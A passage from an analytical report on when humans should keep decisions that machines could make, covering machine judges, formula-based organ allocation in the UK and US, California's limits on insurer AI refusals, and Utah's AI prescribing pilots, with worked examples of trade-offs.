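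The other difficulty is that the virtue Adelstein most wants could be a fault in a judge. People need to know the law before they act, so a court can't punish them under moral conclusions that the judge reached afterward. A reflective AI might understand this and apply laws it thinks mistaken, as human judges do. It would then need to know when a law is too unjust to apply, which is hard for people too.

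If a machine did qualify, it could feel the gravity of a sentence and be held accountable for it. It might also become subject to judgment itself, since Adelstein suggests giving AIs political rights, and a being with legal rights could also have legal duties. Under Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument, a machine could then sit on a jury, as long as punishment meant something to it.

If a machine judge were a moral agent, it would raise objections that don't apply to today's tools. Judges must be independent, but a company that could retrain a judge between hearings would have more control over it than any government has over a human court. A moral agent should also be able to refuse an order it finds abhorrent, so a court that gave the machine no way to resign might be wronging it. And if copies of one system heard every case, the whole country would in effect have a single judge, with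 the same blind spots at trial and on appeal. The same problem arises when every employer uses one hiring model, but a convicted person can't seek a verdict elsewhere.

### A human must agree, but need not have the last word

As long as no machine is known to be a moral agent, the surviving arguments give a reason to keep humans in charge of condemnation. The strength of that reason depends on how much harm results from keeping them there. Suppose that of 1,000 defendants, 800 are guilty and 200 are innocent. A jury and a system each convict 90 percent of the guilty, but the jury convicts 10 percent of the innocent and the system only 5 percent. Leaving verdicts to the jury then sends ten more innocent people to prison. A strict defender of human judgment has to accept that result, and it would be hard to explain to any of the ten how a wrongful conviction by a jury showed him more respect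 than a correct acquittal by the system.

The arguments don't force that choice. They hold that nobody should be condemned unless a human being, or some other moral agent, is prepared to condemn him. They do not hold that a human's willingness should be enough. A court could therefore require both the jury and the system to find the defendant guilty. If their mistakes were independent, the results would be:

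| Who must find guilt | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Jury | 20 | 80 |
| System | 10 | 80 |
| Both | 1 | 152 |

In reality the same misleading evidence would often fool both, so more than one innocent person would go to prison and fewer than 152 guilty people would go free. Fewer innocent people would still be convicted than under either alone, and people who could answer for the decision would have made every conviction.

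The harm falls on victims instead. In the example, 72 more guilty people are acquitted than with a jury alone, including some who broke a victim's jaw. Criminal courts already accept this kind of harm when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. But victims also have a claim to recognition. Susienka notes that judges owe them justice and respect, and a court that acquits the man who attacked them gives them little of either.

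## Organs for transplant: ranking patients by formula

There are too few organs for everyone who needs one, so however the choice is made, some patients have to wait and some of them die. Transplant services have ranked patients by formula for decades. Committees decide which factors the formula counts, a computer ranks the patients, and surgeons accept or decline each organ offered to their patients.

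### How a liver reaches a patient

Before 2018, the UK offered donor livers to transplant centres based on where the donor was, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimating who needed a transplant most (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). In 2013 a working group began looking for the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. It recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit, which is how much longer a patient can expect to live with a particular liver than without a transplant.

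The National Liver Offering Scheme has worked this way since March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, sets out the steps in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). For an adult donor who has died by brain-stem criteria, they are roughly these:

1. The most urgent patients get the first offers, in order of waiting time. If the liver is suitable for splitting, part of it then goes to a child or small adult where possible.
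2. If the liver is still available, a computer picks one of two adult lists at random. It has a 90 percent chance of picking the main list, for chronic liver disease and liver cancer, and a 10 percent chance of picking a list for "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching.
3. On the main list, the computer keeps patients with a suitable blood group who weigh within 20 kg of the donor.
4. One statistical model estimates how long each of these patients would survive without a transplant. Another estimates how long they would survive with this liver. Together the models use 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and tumour size, and six about the donor, including age and cause of death.
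5. The computer subtracts the first estimate from the second. The result is the Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer.
6. The patient's centre has 45 minutes to accept or decline. If it declines, the offer passes to the next patient.

Surgeons often decline offers. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 4,910 livers reached the random draw in the scheme's first seven and a half years, excluding the first wave of Covid. Surgeons accepted and transplanted 2,598 of them through offers to named patients. One patient received 34 offers. But a surgeon can accept a named offer only for the person named, so she can refuse the formula's choice but can't substitute her own.

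The UK uses a formula to allocate some livers, but doctors still choose the patient for one large group, those from donors whose hearts have stopped. These livers are about twice as likely to fail as others, and they go first to the centre in the donor's zone.

Deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, and survival after transplant did not get worse. The later record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, depending on the year. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the formula's effect from that of the pandemic or changes in the supply of donors.

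### The American lung score

The United States ranked most people waiting for a lung by a similar method from 2005 to 2023. The Lung Allocation Score looked only one year ahead and gave extra weight to urgency. Let W be the number of days a patient could expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and P the number of days in the first year after one. The benefit is P − W. The formula then subtracted W a second time:

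raw score = (P − W) − W = P − 2W

The raw score could run from −730 to 365, so a last step put it on a scale from 0 to 100:

Lung Allocation Score = 100 × (raw score + 730) / 1,095

Two invented patients show what the second subtraction does.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Days without a transplant (W) | 200 | 60 |
| Days with a transplant (P) | 360 | 200 |
| Benefit (P − W) | 160 | 140 |
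| Raw score (P − 2W) | −40 | 80 |
| Lung Allocation Score | 63.0 | 74.0 |

Patient A would gain more days, but patient B gets the lung because he is closer to death. The designers counted W twice because they thought the sickest patients had a special claim, not because the survival data required it.

In 2023 a composite score replaced this one. Urgency and expected survival over five years can each contribute up to 25 of its 100 points. Another 25 are for children and people who once donated an organ, 15 are for patients who are biologically hard to match, and 10 are for how efficiently the lung can get to the patient. The new score still involves value judgments, but the weights make them easier to see.

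### Why younger liver patients lost out

In the UK, patients noticed a problem with the liver score before its official monitors did. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) is a bile duct disease that is often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. According to PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme patient survey*, people with PSC told the charity in 2022 that they faced very long waits, but the scheme's monitoring committee had not raised any concern about these waits.

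In 2024 researchers showed how strongly the score depended on age. They used the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish transplant unit had assessed since 2002, supplemented with synthetic data. They modelled the scores the formula would give the 1,808 people who had complete records and were ill enough to join the list. The table gives the median score for each age group.

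| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older and younger patients were equally ill by the standard measure, yet the older patients scored almost twice as high. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the list, while many younger ones had to become severely ill first. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not prioritise patients by age.

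Two features of the formula together produce this result. The model of survival without a transplant predicts that younger patients will live much longer than older ones, which lowers their calculated benefit. The model of survival with a transplant doesn't make up for this, because it stops counting at five years, or about 1,826 days. Younger and older patients therefore get nearly the same figure, even though a young person with a new liver may live for decades.

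The first prediction may also be wrong. Before 2018, doctors tried to give livers to the patients who needed them most, so the records don't show how long those patients would have lived without a transplant. If this hid more deaths among the young than among the old, the model would overestimate how long young people can wait. The researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data might limit the model's accuracy, but they did not show that these biases explain the whole gap.

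A point in the formula's favor is that death rates on the waiting list became equal across age groups after it came into use. Part of what younger patients lost therefore seems to have been an advantage they had held over older ones.

NHS Blood and Transplant made some changes as problems emerged. In 2023, for example, it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. It also commissioned a formal review. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups asked the reviewers to reconsider the weight given to age, publish the calculation in a form people could follow, and count quality of life, which a score based only on survival leaves out. One patient, who was 39 at transplant, had waited more than three years and by the second year could do little but nap on the sofa.

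The review's draft report recommended that age no longer count as an unadjusted variable. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the draft also proposed a score based on need, a tool for calculating it, and an appeals process. In his *Medical Director Bulletin* message for December 2025 and January 2026, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, would lead its implementation. He gave no date for a new formula, so younger patients were still ranked by the old one at the start of 2026.

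### Five years or a lifetime

Suppose one liver would suit either a 25-year-old or a 65-year-old, and the doctors can predict survival perfectly.

| Expected years of life | 25-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, without a transplant | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| **Gain over five years** | **0.7** | **2.5** |
| Whole life, without a transplant | 8 | 2.5 |
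| Whole life, with a transplant | 43 | 12.5 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **35** | **10** |

Over five years the older patient gains more than three times as much, and over a lifetime the younger one does. Both calculations are correct, and better predictions would not show which should count. The outcome account doesn't settle the matter because it includes no rule for comparing the two lives at stake.

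The scheme's designers had a practical reason for stopping at five years, since they lacked longer-term data. Now that they have more, they could extend the window, but then the older patient would lose the liver. A compromise is harder than it looks. Suppose the score is a weighted average of the two gains, and w is the weight on the lifetime gain. The younger patient comes first when

35w + 0.7(1 − w) > 10w + 2.5(1 − w),

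which is true whenever w is above about 0.07. Lifetime gains are such large numbers that giving them even a tenth of the weight decides the matter.

Other measures are possible. The 65-year-old gets the liver if it should go to whoever will die soonest without it, and the 25-year-old gets it if everyone should have a fair chance of reaching old age. A committee that picks a measure because the data are available has still chosen between these patients, even if nobody on it meant to.

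### Ten years of argument about kidneys

American kidney patients had the same dispute in reverse. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how the national transplant network spent about a decade rewriting its rules for kidneys from deceased donors. The old rules relied heavily on waiting time, so a kidney that might have lasted 30 years could go to someone with only a few years to live. In 2007 the network's kidney committee proposed ranking people largely by the extra years of life a transplant would give them.

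That plan would have moved many kidneys from older patients to younger ones. Patients and doctors objected at public meetings and in written comments. Some said it was unfair to older people, and some said hardly anyone could follow the calculation. The committee then suggested matching most kidneys to patients close to the donor's age, but federal civil rights officials raised concerns about age discrimination.

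In 2013 the network approved a compromise that took effect at the end of 2014. The 20 percent of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20 percent of adult patients with the longest expected survival. Waiting time still counts heavily for the other kidneys. It now runs from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later. This change helped patients, many of them Black, whose doctors had been slow to refer them.

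Robinson gives much of the credit to practices that other designers of algorithms could copy. The network debated the rules in public, used simulations to forecast who would gain and lose under each proposal, and published audits after the rules took effect. The forecasts were especially useful because they let older patients see how a formula would affect them before the network adopted it.

Public meetings did not catch every problem. Hospitals commonly estimated kidney function with an equation that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than those of other patients with the same test result. Some Black patients therefore began building up waiting time later than they should have. The network banned this race adjustment only in 2022, and then required hospitals to identify the affected patients so they could get the lost time back. Meetings also favour people who are well enough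 to attend and confident enough to speak, and a patient who has dialysis three times a week may lack both the health and the confidence.

### Is it enough that people write the rule?

Ranking kidney patients by formula seems to leave room for human agency, though some people fear it does not. People argued about what mattered, agreed on a rule and took responsibility for it, and the computer only applies that rule. This may even involve more agency than the older British practice, in which a few doctors at each centre chose patients in private and the public had no formula to argue about.

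The British liver score favours older patients, but it is a stretch to say that the people who wrote the rule chose this result. The working group chose an aim, and statisticians fitted two models to past records. The preference for older patients followed from the combination, so nobody on the group needed to decide that they should come first.

The committee also didn't fully control the software afterwards. In September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally changed how many liver patients appeared on the computer's lists, and it took eight days to reverse. PSC Support points out that changes to the liver scheme which experts had already agreed still hadn't been put into the software after more than five years.

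So the answer works only if the people who write a rule know roughly how it will affect different groups and can change it when they turn out to be wrong. Neither condition requires a human to rank the patients each night. A doctor who unknowingly favours older patients has no more control over that result than a committee whose formula does the same.

Patients have agency too, and the people who write the rule can't exercise it for them. The British Liver Trust gave patients some say over the rule by helping to collect their views for the review. An appeal would let a patient argue that the rule has missed something about her case. At present some doctors make up for the formula's flaws with the livers that centres allocate themselves. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members and wants them to stay under local control until a new formula has proved fair. That is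 a reason to keep human discretion for now, though it would be weaker if a formula properly counted such patients' needs. When doctors use their discretion to help one patient, another at the same centre has to wait.

### Choices with no correct weighting

Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, gives a reason to think no formula could be correct. He draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

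Kozlovski's example, like Tasioulas's choice between teaching and surgery, is about careers. Suppose a person finds neither music nor accounting better overall. If the two jobs were equal, adding $500 a year to the accountant's pay would make accounting better. For most people it wouldn't, so the jobs were not equal. Kozlovski concludes that such cases have no right answer to discover, and that people have to commit themselves to one of the options.

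The liver example passes the same test. If the 65-year-old's gain over a lifetime were 10 years and one month instead of 10 years, most people who were torn between the patients would still be torn. Kozlovski himself mentions the choice between helping the worst off and helping those who would benefit most, and asks which "we as a society" put first.

But if society has to commit to a weight for urgency, it can do so in a rule. Kozlovski's argument counts against asking an AI to find the right weight, because there may not be one, but not against having a computer apply the weight people have committed to. It would be worse for each surgeon to choose a weight for each liver, because two patients with identical records could then live or die depending on who was on duty.

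The British scheme already handles one such conflict without a common scale. Its designers reserved a tenth of the draws for patients with variant syndromes, roughly their share of the people joining the list, rather than trying to work out how many days of survival are worth relief from constant itching. A random draw decides which list gets a given liver, but people chose the odds and review them regularly.

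### Who answers for a death

In October 2024 a child died in Leeds while waiting for a liver. The coroner raised the national shortage of donor livers as a concern, and two directors of NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) replied by letter. They wrote that the pool of potential donors was 18 percent smaller than before the pandemic and that the share of families who agree to donation had fallen from 68 to 59 percent. They also described what they were doing about the shortage and said they were very sorry that the call offering a liver had not come.

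Although the case was about shortage rather than the ranking, it shows that an institution can be made to account for a death on the waiting list. A death that follows from a ranking would be harder to trace. The surgeon is accountable for declining a liver, and NHS Blood and Transplant is accountable for the rule, but nobody decided that a particular patient should be fourth on the night a suitable liver arrived. Even if her family proved that the formula undervalued young people, they would still have to show that a fair formula would have put her first.

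Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine helps to cause a harm, the machine can't be responsible for it, and no person seems to be responsible either. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, cites a European Commission report that separates several such gaps. There may be nobody to give a public account of the harm, nobody to blame, or nobody to pay compensation. The first gap matters most for transplants, and a public body with a published rule can fill it. It is less clear that anybody should be blamed when two people needed a liver and there was only one.

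Rules also make it clearer where to direct a complaint. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that, from the following week, urgent child patients would get priority over adults for suitable adult hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that these children had waited up to five times longer than urgent adults, and that doctors, families and members of parliament had pressed for the change. The service expects the change to increase child heart transplants by a third. Unless more hearts become available, some adults will not get a transplant as a result, and they or their families will know which decision to challenge.

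### Handing over a tragic choice

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. He starts from tragic choices, in which moral duties conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose as well as anyone could and still feel that she has wronged the other. Danaher thinks this feeling is a response to something real, and that calculating which choice saves more years of life doesn't remove it.

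Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, pass it to somebody else, or make it and live with the psychological consequences. Each has drawbacks. Passing the choice to another person, for instance, may only move the burden. A machine feels no burden, so Danaher argues that using one can reduce the drawbacks of delegation, provided we accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible in the usual way.

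This conflicts with Susienka's view that somebody must bear the moral weight of a life-changing decision. The disagreement is easier to settle for organs than for prison sentences. A court that sentences a man is judging him, and he may want a person to take responsibility for that judgment. A patient who comes second for a liver has not been judged in that way, and it is hard to see what she gains if a surgeon lies awake over her, while the surgeon, who has to operate again the next day, is considerably worse off.

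Danaher claims only that delegation is sometimes worth it, and accepts that some systems make tragic choices harder for the people who design them. The liver score may be one of those systems, because a committee that sets a five-year window makes thousands of tragic choices at once, while a surgeon with two patients makes one. The committee's members never meet the patients, which probably makes the choices easier to bear but also easier to overlook. The scheme calculates scores to five decimal places to avoid ties. Anyone who mistakes that precision for moral accuracy is no longer just delegating the choice, but denying that it was tragic.

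People may also delegate for worse reasons than Danaher has in mind. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. Each participant faced a choice between a donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and one that would buy vitamin A for seven. In most versions, the researchers paid out one in ten of these donations. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant.

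Participants delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI, both when choosing who would receive a donation and when choosing which donation to destroy. They can't have chosen the AI to spare another person the burden, because the researchers reused a choice the human delegate was making anyway. Hüholt and Szech found evidence that people were shifting responsibility. Participants also rated an AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if the donation was real. The researchers had told them nothing about how good the AI was, so they apparently believed this because it made delegating easier to justify.

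The first experiment used mostly students, and neither involved doctors or dying patients, so the results may not carry over to hospitals. They are still a reason for suspicion when an official says that an algorithm is better at hard moral choices, since the official may have something to gain from believing it. Hüholt and Szech cite other research, which found that people punish a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if a machine made the choice. In a study of imaginary layoffs, people deciding on their own behalf were more eager to delegate to an AI, while some of those affected preferred a human.

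Surgeons are less able to shift blame this way, because a national rule assigns the livers even if they would rather choose. The bodies that write such rules may be more tempted to do so, since they can present the window or the weight on age as a technical detail. This would be harder if they had to publish, before adopting a formula, which groups of patients it moves up or down the list and the names of the people who approved it.

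## Medical care: refusals kept for doctors, prescriptions given to machines

Unlike the allocation of livers, most medical decisions do not make patients compete with each other. A doctor proposes a treatment, an insurer decides whether to pay for it, and a pharmacist dispenses the drug. California and Utah have made opposite choices about which of these steps need a human. California bars software from refusing care that a doctor has requested, while Utah is testing software that prescribes drugs to patients who have not seen a doctor.

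### California's rule on refusals

American health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it. Under *California SB 1120* (2024), a law reproduced in AGORA, an insurer's software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

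An insurer can reasonably conclude that software may legally approve requests, although the law does not expressly allow it. One sentence of the law, read alone, would reserve every finding of medical necessity for a clinician, but it refers back to a rule that covers only refusals and changes. Another passage lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests.

The software must use the patient's own clinical information, not just data about groups. If the insurer refuses, it must give the patient its clinical reasons in writing and give her doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. According to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), standard decisions are due within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours, and the state can fine insurers that miss these deadlines or misuse AI.

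Only clinicians could refuse care in California even before the AI clause, according to a state Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. But insurers could satisfy that rule with very little human judgement. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help them refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Customers sued Cigna in California that year. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so the new law rules out that practice more clearly than the old one did. However, it sets no minimum time, and an insurer could still give its reviewers a summary and a recommendation and expect them to agree.

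Another lawsuit from 2023 concerns a tool that UnitedHealth used to predict how long patients would need nursing care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs alleged that patients won about 90 percent of their appeals against refusals based on these predictions, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. If the allegations are right, patients appealed about 20 of every 10,000 refusals and won about 18. Those wins are weak evidence that the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But a right to appeal does little to protect patients when almost none of them use it.

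In 2025, Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas also passed laws on insurers' use of algorithms to refuse care. To judge whether such laws help, regulators need more than the refusal rate, which California audits. A lower rate could mean that insurers refuse necessary care less often, or that they pay for more useless care. The number of refusals that independent reviewers later overturn would be more informative.

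### Why only refusals?

The outcome account easily explains a rule that covers only refusals. A wrongful refusal can leave a patient without treatment she needs, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money, though it can also expose her to unnecessary surgery.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 are for necessary care. Its software would refuse 130 requests, including 45 of the necessary ones. A clinician then reads those 130 and approves 40, 30 necessary and 10 not.

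| | Software alone | Clinician reviews each proposed refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary care refused | 45 | 15 |
| Unnecessary care approved | 15 | 25 |
| Requests a clinician reads | 0 | 130 |

The review results in 30 more patients getting care they need and 10 more getting care they don't. Leaving aside the clinician's time, it is worthwhile unless an unnecessary treatment is more than three times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Having a clinician read all 1,000 requests would take far more time and would delay care for patients whose requests the software would approve at once.

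The clinician in this example can only turn refusals into approvals, so she cannot add wrongful refusals. The evidence that judges' overrides usually lower accuracy is therefore less worrying here. California's rule, by contrast, also lets a clinician refuse a request that the software would have approved. If the software were reliable enough, the outcome account would support making its approvals final.

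Requiring doctors to make refusals may help patients even if doctors judge no better than software. An insurer saves money when it refuses care, and software makes refusing almost free. If every refusal takes ten minutes of a doctor's time, the insurer has a reason to pay for cheap treatments instead of disputing them, though this depends on doctors actually spending that time.

Supporters of the law gave a different kind of reason. In statements published by the California Senate, one supporter said the law would preserve "the human element", and the president of the California Medical Association said AI should never replace a physician's expertise and compassion. If a human decision is valuable in itself, it is not obvious why only refusals need one, since approving a risky operation can change a patient's life as much as refusing it.

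A defender of the agency account could answer that somebody must justify a refusal to the patient, whereas a patient who gets what she asked for has no complaint. Susienka's argument about prison sentences similarly suggests that a person who denies treatment should have to face what that means for the patient. But this shows only that refusals need more justification than approvals, and a published rule with a good explanation might provide it.

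A better answer is that an approved treatment already has a human decision behind it. The patient's doctor examined her and asked for the treatment, and the software only lets that decision stand. If the software refuses, it overrules the doctor. The agency account can therefore support the asymmetry with the principle that no machine should overrule a clinician's judgement about a patient. California's law fits this principle, since it also requires that software not "supplant" health care providers' decisions.

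The principle has a drawback when the treating doctor is wrong. Doctors sometimes recommend useless or harmful treatments, and even if a system spotted these more reliably than an insurer's clinicians, it could not stop a treatment unless one of those clinicians agreed. The principle also does not support automated prescriptions, because no doctor has made a decision for the software to approve.

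### Utah's AI prescriptions

State and federal laws ordinarily do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements for its pilots, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a programme that suspends particular rules while companies test AI products. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four such health pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

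Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes beyond renewing doctors' prescriptions. An adult with mild or moderate acne fills in a questionnaire and scans her face with her phone. Within about 15 minutes, the AI produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a first prescription. It prescribes only drugs applied to the skin, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's clinicians handle anything else.

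Supervision loosens in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
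- After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a clinician.

To advance, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Given the minimum periods, the last stage cannot begin before 28 December.

The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and disclaims any state endorsement of the technology. It bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause. Patients keep their usual legal remedies for physical harm, except where the waiver removes them. These terms narrow the responsibility gap because an injured patient knows whom to sue even if no doctor chose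 her drug.

### What the renewal pilot has found

Doctronic's pilot has run for longer. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes how it started in January with 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the treatment is still working. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

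About three months into the agreement, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from a small sample in the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In 97 percent, either the first physician or a second one found renewal appropriate. If Nolla's 95 percent target applied to Doctronic, it would pass only by counting the second physician's approvals, so the state needs to define agreement precisely.

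The AI passed the other 28 percent of requests to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. It refused none by itself. Utah's renewal pilot resembles California's rule in that software may recommend approval but a human handles every possible refusal. The difference is that a wrong approval in Utah can directly harm the patient.

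Doctors raised this danger early. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned about the pilot only after the state signed the agreement. TechTarget quotes the signers as arguing that renewals require "reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses and catch new problems. The American College of Physicians (ACP) added that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

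The state declined the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the doctors' concern about the first phase, but they also objected to what would follow it. The state did involve members of the medical board in planning Nolla's pilot.

ACP also argued that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself show that the AI is safe. One reason is that the reviewing physicians relied on information the AI had gathered. If its questions miss a symptom, the physician may miss it too, and the pilot will record an agreement. Catching such mistakes would require examining some patients independently or having the state track what happened to them later.

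An AI that renews prescriptions should be compared with how doctors actually renew them, which may involve a short message and no examination. When Utah considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' health records, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the information available to the AI with what American clinicians routinely have for renewals. The AI's lack of a patient's record is a weakness only if the patient's alternative is a doctor who would have read it.

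### How fast should supervision loosen?

On the outcome account, the amount of supervision should depend on evidence of how well the AI performs. At first nobody knows how often it will make a serious mistake, so checking every prescription is worth a physician's time. As good results accumulate, each extra check is likely to prevent less harm, and the physician could use that time to see patients, such as someone with a suspicious mole.

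But 100 patients are too few to rule out uncommon harms. If serious harm occurred in 3 percent of cases, the chance of seeing none among 100 patients would be 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. A first stage with no serious harm would therefore be consistent with a true rate of almost 3 percent, although acne creams are probably much safer than that. With 500 patients and no serious harm, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such testing helps with common mistakes but may not show how real patients fare over months.

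Sampling can also miss errors. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong, a physician who reviews a random tenth has about a 35 percent chance of seeing none of the ten. Nolla will also review every side effect, so the sample matters mainly for mistakes that patients do not notice, such as a rash that the AI mistook for acne. Sampling more of the cases where the AI was least certain might catch these mistakes better than a flat 10 percent sample.

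A moderate defender of the agency account can accept this schedule, because good results strengthen the case for the AI and a human decision seems to matter little for a mild acne cream. A strict defender cannot accept it, however good the results are. Either way, the patient's own agency counts in favour of the pilot, because she chose the service, gave informed consent and can message a physician at any time.

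### Losing skill

Automation may also change the doctors who remain. Buijsman and colleagues argue that decision support threatens professionals' competence, partly because people using an AI system often cannot tell when it is failing. A broken shovel looks broken, and a radiologist who sees a patient breathe during an MRI scan knows the image will be poor. AI systems seldom give such warnings and can present wrong answers as certain, so users do not know when to stop relying on them and think for themselves.

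Over time, users may also lose the ability to do the task alone. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which finance professionals reported knowing less about their customers and procedures as they relied more on AI, and doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. Auditors who had worked mainly with support systems did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced peers. Students who had used AI to help them give each other feedback wrote shorter, more generic comments when the researchers took the AI away.

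This evidence is uneven. Reports of lost knowledge are weaker evidence than tests would be, and a doctor who becomes less confident may only have learned how often she was wrong. The students' result shows that they depended on the tool, but not that they had lost a skill.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancer. They compared procedures done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients could explain part of the drop, but one would expect a drop if doctors had stopped looking as carefully.

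Whether such a loss harms patients overall depends on how often the AI is available. Suppose doctors find growths in 34 percent of patients with AI, and in 22 percent without it once they have come to depend on it. Before AI they found them in 28 percent. If a is the share of procedures with AI, patients are better off on average when

34a + 22(1 − a) > 28,

which is true when a is above one half. A hospital that uses AI for nine procedures in ten gains even though its doctors have become worse. A hospital that uses it for one in four loses, and so do patients anywhere during a long computer failure.

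Buijsman and colleagues accept that some lost skills do not matter, as when programmers write better code with an AI than they could alone. They worry more about losing control over decisions and values. For patients, the most important skill for physicians to keep is probably noticing when the system is wrong. Utah's stages depend on that skill, since they measure the AI by its agreement with physicians. If dermatologists stop treating ordinary acne, the physicians who check the monthly sample may eventually have little experience treating it. Nolla could reduce this risk by having physicians assess some cases before they see the AI's answer.

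### Relying on guidance one cannot inspect

People constantly follow advice they do not understand, and Ferreira argues in *Inscrutable processes* that this need not reduce their agency. A patient could in theory study medicine to check her doctor's advice, but hardly anyone has the time. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour, in which some people do the reasoning and others act on the results.

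Ferreira distinguishes two ways of following guidance correctly. A child who avoids a hot stove because she knows it burns shows knowing conformity, while one who avoids it only because her parents told her to shows mere conformity. Both avoid the burn, so mere conformity lets people achieve things they could not have worked out for themselves. Someone who refused all guidance she did not understand would achieve less. Ferreira concludes that such guidance supports agency, provided the process reliably reaches a worthwhile end.

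Ferreira admits that mere conformity is second-best. People who do not know why advice works cannot safely apply it in new cases. Some programs for diagnosing skin cancer learned to treat a ruler in a photograph as a sign of cancer, because doctors more often place rulers beside growths that turn out to be cancerous. A doctor who trusted such a program would not know that it might fail on a photograph taken at home.

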